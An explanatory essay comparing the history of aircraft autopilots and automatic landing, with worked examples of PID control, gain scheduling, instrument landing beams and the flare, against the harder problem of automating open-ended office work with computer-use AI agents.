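# Why flying was automated decades before office and web work

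## What was automated in flight, and what an office agent has to do

An autopilot keeps an aircraft at a chosen attitude, heading, height or path without continuous action from the pilot. The first ones flew in the 1910s, and by the end of the 1960s later ones were landing airliners in fog with passengers aboard. A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates ordinary software, through the screen, keyboard and mouse or through code, to reach a goal a person has given in words. Such agents appeared around 2023. In 2024 they still failed most of the simple tasks in standard tests, and in late 2026 they make almost no mistakes on short, clearly defined office jobs but fail many long ones.

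Engineers automated parts of a pilot's work decades before anyone could automate filing an expense claim. This order is surprising, because pilots train for years and a bad landing can kill everyone aboard, while a new employee can learn to file an expense claim in a morning. The explanation depends largely on which parts of flying were automated, so for each step in the history of flight it helps to ask what the machine did and what people still did.

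### Flight, 1912 to 1969

Lawrence Sperry, son of the American inventor Elmer Sperry, built a stabiliser around gyroscopes, spinning wheels that keep their orientation however their mounting moves. Little (2019), in *Automation of Planes Began 9 Years After the Wright Bros Took Flight*, dates the invention to 1912. Sperry demonstrated it on 18 June 1914 at an aircraft safety competition on the Seine near Paris. He flew past the judges with both hands in the air. Then his mechanic, Emil Cachin, climbed about seven feet out along a wing. The aircraft banked under the extra weight and the stabiliser levelled it again, as Scheck recounts in *Lawrence Sperry*. The crowd could see the ailerons, the hinged surfaces that roll an aircraft, moving to compensate, according to *Aircrew and Automation* (1985), a presidential address to the Royal Institute of Navigation. On the last pass both men stood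 on the wings, leaving the pilot's seat empty.

The machine held the wings and nose level, and people did the rest. Scheck also reports that the device took off and landed unassisted with a French officer aboard, but none of the parts Scheck lists could measure height above the ground, so this can hardly have been an automatic landing in the later sense. The aviation writer William Cathcart nevertheless declared that the human factor "can now be entirely eliminated", as quoted in Invention & Technology's *Flying Blind*. The French military found the apparatus too heavy and a hindrance in combat manoeuvres. It languished until instrument flying gave pilots so much to do at once that they wanted the help. Around 1929 TIME described a successor that had guided a three-engined Ford transport for nearly 60 trial hours, with the pilot scarcely touching the controls except at take-off and landing.

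Automatic landing was harder, because the aircraft had to find the ground. On 23 August 1937 two US Army captains, Carl Crane and George Holloman, and an engineer, Raymond Stout, took off from Wright Field in Ohio in a Fokker transport and switched on their equipment. Guided by five radio beacons, the aircraft turned towards a neighbouring airfield, descended and landed without their help. The operators on the ground did nothing after starting the transmitters, according to Radio-Craft (1937). Smithsonian magazine's *The First Autolanding* and the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *First Automatic Airplane Landing* treat this as the first automatic landing. The project had little money, and the inventors bought some of the materials themselves. The Army did not follow it up.

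The landing on 16 January 1945 that often begins British accounts was not the world's first, but it has a better claim to be the ancestor of what airlines use. A Boeing 247 belonging to Britain's wartime radar researchers followed radio beams down to the runway and landed by day, and on 21 February it did so again at night in heavy fog. The beams came from an American system that became the basis of the instrument landing system, the radio guidance that airports still use. A pilot, Frank Griffiths, sat at the controls throughout the January landing. Pilots were slow to trust the system. A contributor to *The first autoland in commercial service?*, a thread on a pilots' forum, recalls that none of the pilots would let the Boeing touch down at night without switching on its lights at about 100 feet, although in other accounts it landed in complete darkness.

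On 21 September 1947 a four-engined C-54 transport of the US Army Air Forces took off automatically from Stephenville, Newfoundland, and landed twelve hours and five minutes later at Brize Norton, England. Neither pilot nor navigator interfered with the equipment, according to *Navigation in Automatic Flight* (1948). A 1948 Air Force article, reprinted in This Day in Aviation's *1 September 1947*, says the controller raised the wheels at 50 feet and the flaps at 1,000. It held a preset compass heading until a counter reached a preset number of miles, then homed on a radio station, lowered the wheels, circled down at 500 feet a minute and followed the glide path to the runway. Some touchdowns were hard, and the project's pilot, Thomas Wells, said the system was at "the Model 'T' stage".

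People had plenty to do before and during that flight. They chose the headings and distances, taxied the aircraft into position and pushed the button. A New Zealand newspaper of that week (Papers Past) reported that two ships and a lorry sent out the beams that guided the aircraft. The Press, in *Aircraft Flies Atlantic Without a Pilot* (1947), mentioned an "emergency crew of nine", and five observers flew with them. Colonel Gillespie, in command, said the crew could have slept but were too interested in watching the equipment, though monitoring it was their job. An Associated Press report from the previous year, *No Hand Need Touch Controls* (Papers Past), said the aircraft was not designed to fly without a crew.

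On 10 June 1965, a British European Airways Trident jet flew eighty people from Paris to Heathrow and landed partly under automatic control. *Ear‐to‐ground* (1965), a news item in an aircraft engineering journal, describes an "Autoflare" landing, which the British authorities had approved a week earlier. The autopilot controlled the nose, including the flare, when the nose is raised just above the runway to slow the descent before touchdown. The pilots, who could already see the runway, steered left and right by hand. Many histories, including Smithsonian magazine's, nevertheless count this as the first automatic landing in passenger service. A Trident had landed fully automatically in March 1964, but on a test flight. A detailed but unsourced chronology in the pilots' forum thread dates the first complete automatic touchdown with passengers to February 1967, by a Pan American Boeing 727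 at New York, followed by a Trident at Heathrow in May.

None of this yet helped passengers travelling in fog, which was its purpose. The French Caravelle was the first aircraft approved to land in very low visibility (Category III), and the usual date given is 28 December 1968. Pilots' recollections differ. The same chronology has a French approval in March 1967, and a post in *Trident Autoland* puts it in November 1968. These may be different stages of one process. The forum accounts agree that the first use was on 9 January 1969, when an Air Inter Caravelle with passengers aboard landed automatically in Paris under the crew's supervision, with visibility along the runway down to 200 metres and cloud at 20 metres. The Trident fleet was approved in 1972, and by 1980 Tridents had made more than 50,000 automatic landings in service.

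More than thirty-one years passed between Crane's Fokker and the Caravelle. In *Fog Landings for Airliners* (1963), Stewart described a research aircraft landing itself at London on a day when fog and snow had stopped the airlines, and complained that almost nothing had been done for the ordinary user.

### Office work, before and after language models

Some offices also automated early. In November 1951 the British catering firm J. Lyons ran a bakery valuation on LEO, a computer its own staff had built, and large employers soon put their payrolls on computers. These jobs were arithmetic on records that clerks had already typed into a fixed format. People still did the rest: reading the letter, deciding which form it called for, copying figures from one system to another, and noticing when a figure looked wrong.

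Scripts took over some of the copying. Spreadsheet users recorded macros, which replay a series of commands. Later, software firms sold what they called robotic process automation, meaning programs that work other programs through their screens, much as a clerk would. A developer specifies each step, such as opening the supplier's page, copying the number in a particular box, pressing the button with a certain label, and putting the number in a particular column. The script can run all night, repeating these steps thousands of times. But if the supplier redesigns the page or a pop-up window covers the button, the script stops or, worse, copies the wrong number. Because it contains only the steps and not their purpose, it can't find another way to get the same result, and someone has to fix it.

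A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text, and often images, that produces text and can operate tools. Around 2023, developers began connecting these models to browsers and other programs, and in October 2024 the AI company Anthropic released a model that took screenshots as input and returned mouse movements and keystrokes. A person could type "find last quarter's travel invoices and put the totals in the budget sheet", and the agent would work out the steps. If a button had moved, the agent could look for it. People supply the goal and the passwords, and they check the result, though checking can take nearly as long as doing the work.

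### State, observation, action and reward

The same four terms describe Sperry's stabiliser and an agent paying invoices. The *state* is the set of facts about a system that, together with the actions taken, determine what it will do next. An *observation* is the information the machine receives about the state, which may be far from complete. An *action* changes the state. A *reward* is a score for how well things are going. The next state depends on the present one, the action and any outside disturbance, s′ = f(s, a, w), but the machine receives only o = h(s). The state is *observable* if s can be worked out from the observations over time. A *controller* repeatedly compares what it measures with a target and acts to reduce the difference, and this cycle is a *feedback loop*.

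When Cachin stepped onto the wing, the state that mattered was the angle of bank, the rate at which it was changing, the airspeed and his weight out on one side. The observation was the angle between the aircraft and the gyroscope, and the action was a movement of the ailerons. Sperry's device did not learn, so it needed no reward signal, but its designer wanted the bank angle as close to zero as possible. That standard is a simple function of the angle the gyroscope measured, so the instrument reading also showed how well the device was doing.

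Suppose a manager asks an agent to pay the month's supplier invoices and query anything that looks wrong. The state includes the mailbox, the accounts and the bank balance, but also the fact that a colleague settled one invoice by phone, and the manager's unstated idea of what looks wrong. The agent observes one screen at a time. Its actions are clicks, keystrokes and messages, some of which can't be undone. The reward depends on the right suppliers getting the right sums, but no number on the screen shows how far the agent is from that goal, and the first sign of a mistake may be an angry call three weeks later.

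### Three meanings of "automated"

"Automated" can describe three different achievements, and arguments about which kind of work machines took over first often go wrong by confusing them. The first is a demonstration, in which the system works, perhaps only once, with its inventors on hand, as in the 1937 landing and the Atlantic crossing. The second is routine service under supervision, in which ordinary crews use the system within approved limits and a person stands ready to take over. Airline landings in fog reached that level around 1970 and have stayed there. The third is operation with nobody watching.

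Supervision takes work, and the supervisor can fail. During the Navy's trials of Sperry's stabiliser at San Diego, the officer assigned to them, Patrick Bellinger, kept taking the controls whenever the device seemed slow. On one flight he held back too long, and the aircraft flew into the bay.

Passenger aircraft still rarely fly without someone monitoring them. The closest example is an emergency system that the avionics firm Garmin makes for aircraft whose pilot can no longer fly. In its first real emergency, in December 2025, it picked an airport in Colorado, announced itself by radio in a synthetic voice and landed a twin-engined turboprop there. Even then, controllers cleared the airspace and ground crews stood by. Offices had unwatched operation earlier, since a payroll run or a nightly script needs no one in the room, but those jobs had fixed steps. For an agent given a goal in words,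 a polished demonstration in 2024 is as poor a guide to routine service as the C-54 flight was to the airlines of 1947.

### The claim under test

The claim is that the control part of flying was easier to automate than open-ended work on a computer. The control part means keeping attitude, heading, height, speed and the path to the runway close to set values. A task is open-ended when its goal, the possible actions or the test of success is not fully specified in advance. The fair standard for automation in both cases is routine service under supervision. The claim does not cover payroll arithmetic or the pilot's job as a whole. Airliners of the 1950s carried a cockpit crew of five. As Little recounts, automation and better equipment removed the flight engineer, the radio operator and the navigator, but the two pilots remain.

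Flying could have been automated first without being easier to automate. British European Airways paid for automatic landing because fog could close its home airport for days, while most American airlines saw little reason to buy it. Demand therefore explains some of the dates in flight, but much less about offices, where employers had been paying since the 1950s for any clerical automation that worked. Computing power is a better alternative explanation, since language models need far more of it than anyone had in 1965. But Sperry managed with four gyroscopes and some compressed air, and the amount of machinery a task needs is a fair part of how hard it is to automate.

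Four reasons for the difference come up often. First, an autopilot's errors tend to shrink because it corrects them with each new measurement, whereas an early mistake in a long office task can go unnoticed and affect every later step. Second, airports and regulators rebuilt the pilot's surroundings to suit machines, with radio beams and protected runways, while most websites and offices are still set up for human readers. Third, instruments can measure nearly everything that matters for holding a path, but much of what matters in an office is either known to someone who hasn't written it down or stored in a system the agent cannot open. Fourth, an autopilot can measure how well it is doing many times a second, while an office agent may get feedback only once, at the end, or not at all.

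## How an autopilot keeps an aircraft on course

An autopilot does not need a general understanding of flying. A few numbers describe how an aircraft moves, and applying a simple rule often enough keeps them close to the values the pilot has chosen.

### Twelve numbers

Twelve numbers describe the motion of a rigid aircraft at any instant: three each for its position, velocity, attitude (the angles of roll, pitch and yaw) and rates of rotation. Newton's laws determine how they change. Lift, drag, thrust and weight change the velocity, which changes the position. Twisting forces from the air, mainly on the control surfaces, change the rotation rates, which change the attitude. Engineers use wind tunnels and test flights to measure how strong the forces are at each speed, air density and angle of the wing to the airflow. Given the twelve numbers, the control settings and the wind, a computer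 can then calculate where the aircraft will be a second from now. The aircraft's earlier path has almost no effect on the result. An aircraft flying level at 3,000 m and 120 m/s responds to its controls in the same way whether it climbed or descended to get there.

These calculations are greatly simplified. *Derivation and definition of a linear aircraft model*, a NASA reference work by Duke, Antoniewicz and Krambeer, assumes a rigid aircraft of constant mass above a flat Earth that does not rotate. Real wings bend, engines burn fuel and the Earth turns, but these effects are small in the second or less before the autopilot measures again, and its next correction deals with any error they cause.

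### Correcting a 100-metre error

Suppose an aircraft is flying 100 m below the height its pilot has selected. The autopilot subtracts the measured height from the target and commands a climb of 0.1 m/s for every metre of error, so the first command is 10 m/s, about 2,000 feet a minute. Suppose also that the autopilot updates the command once a second and that the aircraft reaches each new climb rate immediately, though real aircraft take a little time to respond. After one second 90 m remain, so the command drops to 9 m/s. Each second removes a tenth of the remaining error, which falls to about 35 m after 10 seconds and 4 m after 30. The aircraft levels off gradually without any instruction about when to stop climbing.

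Engineers call this proportional control, and the 0.1 is its *gain*. The rule doesn't forecast or plan. If the aircraft is heavier than expected and climbs at only 8 m/s, the next measured error is slightly larger, so the rule commands a slightly faster climb than it otherwise would.

If the surrounding air sinks steadily at 1 m/s, the error stops shrinking at 10 m, where the rule commands a climb of 1 m/s that just cancels the downdraught. Doubling the gain would halve this error but not remove it. An integral term removes it by adding up the error over time and commanding extra climb in proportion to the total. While any error remains, the total keeps changing, so the command can settle only when the error is zero. Åström and Murray (2020) prove this in *Feedback Systems* for any process that settles, and note that it is sometimes called "the magic of integral action".

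If the integral term adds 0.0025 m/s of climb each second for every metre of error, the 10 m error falls to about 2 m within a minute and to less than half a metre after 100 seconds. By then the integral term is supplying nearly all of the 1 m/s of climb needed to offset the downdraught, although no instrument on board has measured it.

If the same aircraft starts 100 m low with the integral term running, the accumulated error has grown too large by the time the aircraft reaches the target, so it overshoots by about 9 m before coming back. MIT's *Integral Feedback* (2025) explains that an integral term removes steady errors but usually makes the system somewhat less stable.

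A derivative term, which responds to how fast the error is changing, can help reduce the overshoot. Åström and Murray explain that the proportional and derivative terms together act on a forecast of the error, made by extending its present trend in a straight line. An aircraft 100 m low and closing at 10 m/s will be 80 m low in two seconds, so a controller that looks two seconds ahead commands 8 m/s instead of 10 and eases off sooner. The drawback is that the derivative term amplifies jitter in the measurements, because jitter resembles rapid change.

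With all three terms, the command is

u = k<sub>p</sub>·e + k<sub>i</sub>·∫e dt + k<sub>d</sub>·de/dt

where e is the error and the three k's are gains that an engineer chooses. This is the PID controller, for proportional, integral and derivative. Åström and Murray cite a survey of more than eleven thousand controllers in refineries, chemical plants and paper mills, in which 97% of those holding a quantity steady used this scheme. Flying is one of many jobs that suit it.

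### Correcting too seldom

So far the autopilot has corrected the climb once a second. The arithmetic for any other interval is short. In still air, with proportional control alone, each update turns the old error into

new error = old error × (1 − gain × interval)

With a gain of 0.1 and an interval of one second, the multiplier is 0.9. Longer intervals give the results below, where a minus sign means the aircraft is above its target.

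| Seconds between updates | Multiplier | Error after 1, 2, 3 and 4 updates (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 90, 81, 73, 66 |
| 10 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 15 | −0.5 | −50, 25, −12.5, 6 |
| 20 | −1 | −100, 100, −100, 100 |
| 25 | −1.5 | −150, 225, −338, 506 |

With a 20-second interval, the aircraft climbs at 10 m/s until it is 100 m too high, then descends for 20 seconds until it is 100 m too low, and repeats this forever. With a 25-second interval, every correction leaves it further off than before. The error dies away only if the multiplier lies between −1 and 1, which means that gain times interval must be greater than 0 and less than 2. The sensor and the arithmetic are perfect in every row of the table, and only the time the aircraft flies on an old command changes.

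A controller that updates slowly can compensate with a lower gain. With a gain of 0.04 and an interval of 25 seconds, the multiplier is zero, and in still air the aircraft arrives exactly on target after one update. But if a 1 m/s downdraught begins just after an update, the aircraft sinks 25 m before the controller responds. With the original gain, no integral term and an update every second, the same downdraught never pushes the aircraft more than 10 m off target. A better model of the aircraft or more careful reasoning wouldn't help the slow controller much, because the downdraught had not arrived when it set its command. Fast correction matters more here. Careful reasoning is more useful for choosing the target height, which is the job of a pilot or air traffic controller.

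### Loops inside loops

Real aircraft take time to reach a new climb rate. To climb, the autopilot has to raise the nose by moving the elevator, the hinged surface on the tail that pitches the aircraft up or down. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Aircraft Longitudinal Autopilots* (2004) test the most obvious design, which feeds the altitude error straight to the elevator, on a linear model of an aircraft. They try positive and negative gains and conclude that it is "clearly NOT going to work".

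The elevator controls height only indirectly. It changes the pitch rate, which changes the pitch angle, which changes the climb rate, which changes the height. When the height error reaches zero, the nose is still up and the aircraft is still climbing, so it overshoots the target, and the opposite correction also comes too late. At the start of a climb, the aircraft even sinks slightly, because the tail has to push down to lift the nose.

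Designers solve this by nesting the loops. An outer loop compares the aircraft's height with its target height and sets a target climb rate or pitch angle. An inner loop compares that target with the measured value and moves the elevator. For small angles, climb rate is roughly airspeed multiplied by the angle of the flight path above the horizontal, in radians. The large transport in the MIT notes cruises at 236 m/s, so it needs about 2.4 degrees of extra pitch to climb at the worked example's 10 m/s. If it was flying level with its nose at 2 degrees, the new target is 4.4 degrees. The inner loop might then set a target pitch rate of 2.4 degrees a second, and an innermost loop moves the elevator until a gyroscope measures that rate. As the height error shrinks, the outer loop lowers the pitch target back towards 2 degrees.

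Nested loops also correct disturbances early. If a gust pushes the nose up, the inner loop brings it back down before the height has changed much, leaving the outer loop almost nothing to correct. This only works if the inner loops are much faster than the outer ones. In the simulations of a small interceptor aircraft in *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026), the classical autopilot's pitch-rate loop reached 90% of a commanded rate in 0.06 seconds, and its roll-rate loop did so in 0.10 seconds. The loop outside them, which controlled acceleration at right angles to the flight path, needed 0.16 to 0.20 seconds to reach 90% of its target and more than a second to settle. A person or language model that takes seconds over each decision would be too slow to replace the innermost loop but could set targets for the outermost one.

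Even with an inner pitch loop, the simple altitude controller in the MIT OpenCourseWare notes has a predicted overshoot of 30% and takes 28 seconds to settle. Its altitude gain has to stay very small or the oscillation returns. One reason is that raising the nose trades speed for height, so a good design also has to control the throttle. In level flight, autopilots usually control height with the elevator and airspeed with the throttle. The small-drone autopilot in *Autopilot-Preserving Residual Q-Learning with HJB-Inspired Finite-Action Risk Filtering* (2026) does this too, but in descents it reduces the throttle and controls airspeed through pitch. Controlling height with thrust gives a much slower response in the MIT notes, because the engines have a time constant of 3.5 seconds, compared with 0.25 seconds for the elevator. The simulated controller also commands more thrust than the engines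 can deliver.

To steer, the autopilot converts a difference from the desired track into a heading, the heading error into a bank angle, and the bank error into an aileron movement. When a pilot selects a heading of 270 degrees, the aircraft turns with a bank of usually no more than 30 degrees, according to *Automated Flight Control*, a handbook chapter from the FAA, the US aviation regulator.

Current autopilot software still uses nested loops. *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* (2025) describes how ArduPilot, a free autopilot program for drones, turns altitude error into a target climb rate, climb-rate error into a target vertical acceleration, and acceleration error into thrust. The research autopilot in *ROSplane 2.0* (2025) previously used separate climb and descent commands outside a band around the cruising height. Replacing these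 with nested loops improved its altitude response. PX4, another free program, flies fixed-wing aircraft with two nested controllers that have 11 gains between them, according to *An Adaptive Digital Autopilot for Fixed-Wing Aircraft with Actuator Faults* (2021). If well chosen, those gains are enough to hold height, speed and track in ordinary conditions. Machine learning is often added on top of the classical loops. In the Q-learning work, a trained supervisor makes small changes to the throttle and pitch commands within fixed limits, while the classical loops still fly the aircraft.

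### One flight condition at a time

Most aircraft are naturally stable in pitch. Designers place the centre of gravity far enough forward that a gust which lifts the nose also increases the lift on the tail, and this pushes the nose back down. An aircraft left unattended for a few seconds will therefore normally keep flying much as before. No similar effect restores a lost height or heading. If an aircraft sinks 100 m, no force pulls it back up, so the autopilot has to make that correction. Some fighters, such as the F-16, give up part of their natural stability for agility and depend on computers that correct the pitch many times a second.

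Choosing the gains takes some mathematics, and the true equations of flight are hard to work with because they are not linear. Lift, for instance, grows with the square of airspeed. Engineers usually choose one flight condition, such as level flight at a certain speed and height, and describe only small departures from it, where the equations are almost linear. For a 1% rise in airspeed, a linear model predicts a 2% rise in lift, which is close enough to the actual 2.01%. For a 30% rise in airspeed, it predicts a 60% rise in lift, but the actual rise is 69%.

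After this step the aircraft's behaviour takes the form ẋ = Ax + Bu, where x lists the departures from the chosen condition, ẋ is how fast they are changing, u lists the control movements, and A and B are tables of constants. With equations of this form, engineers can calculate in advance whether a given set of gains will make errors shrink or grow. In *User's Manual for LINEAR, a FORTRAN Program to Derive Linear Aircraft Models*, Duke, Patterson and Antoniewicz (1987) describe NASA software that calculates A and B from the full equations for any aircraft in any phase of flight except hovering. They call such models an essential part of designing control laws.

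A linear model is accurate only near the flight condition it came from, so the gains have to change as the aircraft speeds up or climbs. The twisting force from one degree of elevator grows with the square of airspeed. At 140 m/s it is four times as strong as at 70 m/s in air of the same density, which has the same effect as quadrupling the gain. A simple loop whose gain times interval was 0.6 at the lower speed would have 2.4 at the higher speed, past the stability limit of 2, and would swing wildly. Engineers therefore work out gains for many combinations of speed and height, store them in a table, and have the autopilot move smoothly between entries, a method called gain scheduling. Landing needs its own schedule because the radio guidance gives the aircraft's angle from the ideal path, not its distance. A tenth of a degree is about 17 m at 10 km and less than 2 m at 1 km, so the gains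 in the MIT notes change with range.

Gain scheduling covers a wide range of conditions with simple arithmetic, but someone must first foresee each condition and measure how the aircraft behaves in it. This was feasible because speed, height and a few other quantities, such as flap position, define nearly all the conditions that matter. Nobody has found a similarly short list of quantities that captures how companies' expense systems differ.

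### Where the method breaks

All of this depends on the controls having roughly the effect the designer expected. A stall reverses one of those effects. Lift increases as the wing meets the air at a steeper angle, but past a certain angle the airflow separates from the wing and lift falls. Raising the nose to correct a loss of height then makes the aircraft sink faster.

A simple autopilot can stall an aircraft while working as designed. Many light aircraft have an autopilot that moves the elevator but not the throttle. Suppose the pilot descends with little power, levels off and forgets to add power again. The aircraft slows and begins to sink, so the autopilot raises the nose to hold the height. That adds drag, which slows the aircraft further, and the autopilot keeps raising the nose until the wing stalls. According to the FAA handbook, the same thing can happen if the pilot selects a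 climb rate that the engine cannot sustain. Manufacturers build in limits to help prevent this. In the autopilot described in Garmin's *Pitch Axis and Trim* (2026), for example, commands to change pitch pass through limits on both angle and rate before they reach the motor. Many flight manuals also discourage or forbid altitude hold in moderate or severe turbulence. A false sensor reading can do as much harm as a stall, because the autopilot corrects the measured error even when it differs from the true one.

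Controls also have limited travel. Once the throttle is fully open or the elevator is at its stop, a larger command has no effect and the feedback loop is broken, but the integral term keeps adding up the error. Åström and Murray simulate a car whose cruise control meets a hill too steep for its engine. By the time the car regains its set speed, 20 seconds after reaching the hill, the accumulated total is so large that the throttle stays fully open. The car then runs well past the set speed and takes about another 15 seconds to settle. Engineers call this windup, and they usually limit it by feeding the difference between the commanded and actual control positions back into the integral to stop it growing.

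Damage is harder to handle, because the aircraft no longer matches the model behind the gains. Adaptive controllers adjust their own gains in flight to compensate. *Experimental Flight Testing of a Fault-Tolerant Adaptive Autopilot for Fixed-Wing Aircraft* (2022) worsened PX4's gains by multiplying them by a constant, then tested in flight whether an adaptive controller could recover the lost performance. *A Stochastic Compound Failure Model for Testing Resilience of Autonomous Fixed-Wing Aircraft* (2023) compared the standard PX4 controller with an adaptive one under simulated combinations of failures. With the adaptive method in *Boundary-layer control with unstructured uncertainties with application to adaptive autopilots* (2026), an aircraft lost almost no height when its mass changed.

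A jammed elevator is a harder problem than wrong gains or a change of mass, because no choice of gain can make a jammed surface move, and someone has to find another way to produce the force. In July 1989 a United Airlines DC-10 lost all the hydraulic power that moved its control surfaces. Its crew steered to Sioux City, Iowa, by varying the thrust of the two engines that still worked, and most of the people aboard survived the crash landing. The autopilot had no loop for steering by thrust, so the crew had to reason out a new link between the controls they had and the motion they wanted.

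The last kind of failure can happen when the pilot and the autopilot have different targets, even if every part is working. Autopilots adjust the trim, a slow-moving setting at the tail that takes over any steady effort from the elevator. Much like the integral term that cancelled the downdraught, automatic trim counteracts whatever keeps pushing the aircraft off its target. If a pilot pushes on the control wheel while the autopilot is holding a height, the autopilot treats the push as another disturbance and trims against it. The FAA handbook tells pilots not to "help" an autopilot, because doing so has led to crashes.

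On 26 April 1994, a pilot and the autopilot worked against each other on a China Airlines Airbus A300 approaching Nagoya with 271 people aboard. The first officer, flying by hand, accidentally pressed the lever that selects a go-around, the procedure for abandoning a landing and climbing away. According to the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report 96-5* (1996), thrust increased and the aircraft rose above its path to the runway. The crew then switched on the autopilots with the go-around mode still active. On the captain's instructions, the first officer kept pushing the wheel forward to descend to the runway, while the autopilot moved the whole horizontal tail to its full nose-up position to climb. No warning alerted the crew directly to the conflict. When the aircraft came close to a stall, an automatic protection added thrust, which pitched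 the nose up further. The captain, who had taken over by then, decided to abandon the landing, but the aircraft climbed steeply, stalled and crashed, killing 264 people.

The autopilot's loops had worked as designed, but they could not determine whether the aircraft should be landing or climbing, and the crew did not fully understand which of the two the autopilot was set to do. Airbus had already issued a modification that made the autopilot disconnect if a pilot pushed hard enough on the wheel in go-around mode above 400 feet. It had classed the change as recommended, not mandatory, and China Airlines had not yet modified this aircraft. The French authorities ordered the change that August.

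## Automatic landing and the preparation of runways, airspace and websites

An autopilot can hold an aircraft to any path that its instruments can measure. Landing requires a path that ends on the runway and is accurate to a few metres, and in fog no pilot or machine of the 1940s could see that path. The British government set up the Blind Landing Experimental Unit in 1945 and 1946 to deal with this problem. One idea was to give the pilot a radio picture of the runway as good as the view on a clear day. According to a 1948 paper on the unit's work, reproduced by the Signals Museum, the unit's engineers doubted this would work because the short wavelengths needed for a sharp picture might not get through all weather. They relied instead on transmitters on the ground and connected the autopilot to the receivers.

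### Down two radio beams

The instrument landing system, an international standard since 1948, consists mainly of two radio transmitters. The *localizer* stands beyond the far end of the runway and marks the centre line. It sends out two overlapping signals, one aimed slightly to the left with a 90 Hz tone and one aimed slightly to the right with a 150 Hz tone. An aircraft on the centre line receives both tones equally strongly. If it drifts to one side, one tone becomes stronger, and the autopilot steers to correct the difference. The *glide slope* transmitter, beside the touchdown area, does the same vertically. It usually marks a path 3 degrees above the horizontal, so an aircraft descends one foot for every 19 it travels.

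*Avionics Requirements for All Weather Landing of Advanced SST's* (Osder, 1967), a study by the equipment maker Sperry for NASA, describes a typical jet's landing. The aircraft flies level until it turns onto the localizer beam about 17 km from the runway. The beam narrows towards the transmitter, and at 6 nautical miles (11 km) it measures only about 2,050 feet from edge to centre. A jet flying at 160 knots with 30 degrees of bank has a turning radius of about 3,000 feet, so if it meets the beam at right angles that close in, it will overshoot the centre line however good the autopilot is. Steeper banks would help, but pilots don't like an autopilot to command them near the ground. Controllers therefore have to send aircraft to the beam at a moderate angle and far enough out.

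In a crosswind, an aircraft has to point its nose partly into the wind to track the centre line, which pilots call crabbing. Many autopilots judge sideways drift from the heading, so they treat the crab as drift. Osder calculates that at 160 knots, a 10-degree crab would leave an aircraft with such an autopilot flying 1,890 feet to one side, which is outside the beam within about 5 nautical miles of the transmitter. The usual remedy is an integral term, like the one that cancelled the downdraught in the altitude example, but here it works slowly. One cycle can last several minutes, and the aircraft often reaches the runway only halfway through the first.

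The aircraft flies level for about two minutes while it slows down, then meets the glide slope, lowers its nose and reduces power. At 136 knots on a 3-degree slope, it descends 12 feet a second. An automatic throttle holds the speed.

The glide slope cannot guide the aircraft all the way down, because its angular signal becomes too sensitive near the ground. At 1,000 feet, an aircraft leaves the beam when it is about 240 feet too high or too low, but at 50 feet an error of 12 feet is enough. The autopilot therefore responds less and less to the glide slope as the aircraft descends. By about 50 feet it stops using the signal and holds the nose steady for a second or two.

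From there it depends on a radio altimeter, which measures height from the reflection of a radio signal off the ground directly below. The Blind Landing Experimental Unit had to develop its own radio altimeter because ordinary altimeters, which work from air pressure, are too coarse for this. It could distinguish heights 2 feet apart, according to *The development of Automatic Landing* (Easson, 2011), a forum history by a scientist who worked at the unit in the 1950s.

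### Nine seconds of flare

If the aircraft continued down the glide slope, it would hit the runway at 12 feet a second, and designers build airliner landing gear to withstand about 10. The flare slows the descent with a rule that ties the sink rate to the height:

sink rate = height ÷ 5 + 2

At a height of 50 feet, the rule gives a sink rate of 12 feet per second, which matches the rate along the glide slope, so the change is smooth. The autopilot keeps comparing the actual sink rate with the rule and raises the nose if the aircraft is sinking too fast.

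| Seconds after the flare begins | Height (ft) | Sink rate (ft/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 12 |
| 2 | 30 | 8 |
| 4 | 17 | 5.4 |
| 6 | 8 | 3.6 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.4 |
| 9 | 0 | 2 |

The exact time to touchdown is 5 × ln(12 ÷ 2), or 8.96 seconds. The 2 in the rule is there so that the aircraft is still sinking at 2 feet a second when it touches down. Without it, the sink rate would fall to zero along with the height, and the aircraft would float along the runway without ever touching it. Osder's example uses the same five-second constant but has a slightly gentler touchdown, at 1.5 feet a second.

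The rule controls how hard the aircraft lands much better than where it lands. In their patent *Method and apparatus for producing an aircraft flare path control signal*, the Boeing engineers Lambregts and Hansen (1982) describe a rule of this kind as widely used and point out that it ignores groundspeed. In their example, a 15-knot change in groundspeed moves the touchdown point by about 200 feet. They multiply the height term by the groundspeed, so that a faster aircraft flares in less time and touches down at the same place.

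Feedback alone is not enough for the flare. Osder estimates that even a quick height loop on a large jet needs about 10 seconds to settle after a disturbance. At 120 knots the aircraft covers about 2,030 feet in that time, roughly the length of the whole flare, so the autopilot cannot wait for an error and then correct it. Most designs therefore add a preset nose-up command that begins at the flare height, much as a pilot pulls back on the controls without waiting to see the aircraft sink too fast. Feedback then makes small corrections. The preset command suits only the conditions its designer assumed, so the aircraft has to arrive at the right height, speed and sink rate every time. Osder considers the difficult part over once it does.

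About 8 feet above the runway, many systems turn the nose parallel to the centre line so that the wheels don't land sideways. If the autopilot does this too early, the wind pushes the aircraft off the centre line, and an altimeter error of 2 feet is enough to matter. On the ground, the localizer can continue to provide steering guidance until the aircraft has slowed down.

### How accurate the landings were

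The Blind Landing Experimental Unit had made more than 2,000 fully automatic landings by October 1958, according to *B.L.E.U. Demonstration* (1958), its brief for newsreel companies. The pilot positioned the aircraft, set the runway heading, switched on the guidance for each beam and selected "automatic landing". The pilot then only watched the instruments until touchdown, when steering became manual again.

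Charnley (1959), the unit's head, reported in *Blind Landing* that flight tests in all weathers gave much better results than manual landings in good visibility. The comparison favoured the pilots, since the automatic system did not benefit from good visibility. The system also needed better ground equipment than most airports had. The localizers of the time were not accurate enough for touchdown, so the unit laid a magnetic "leader cable" along each side of the runway for the aircraft to sense. The cables ran for about a mile, and many airports had no room for them.

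In 1961 the FAA sent a DC-7 to Britain to have the system installed. Vice and Muir found in *Evaluation of the BLEU Automatic Landing System* that the aircraft landed consistently, and that a localizer with a more tightly focused signal worked about as well as the cables. Better antennas made the cables unnecessary soon afterwards. A contributor to the thread that Easson started repeats a story that the Belfast, a British military freighter, touched down so precisely on the same spot that it was cracking the runway, so engineers had to vary its landing point. The story is hearsay, though another contributor vouches for it.

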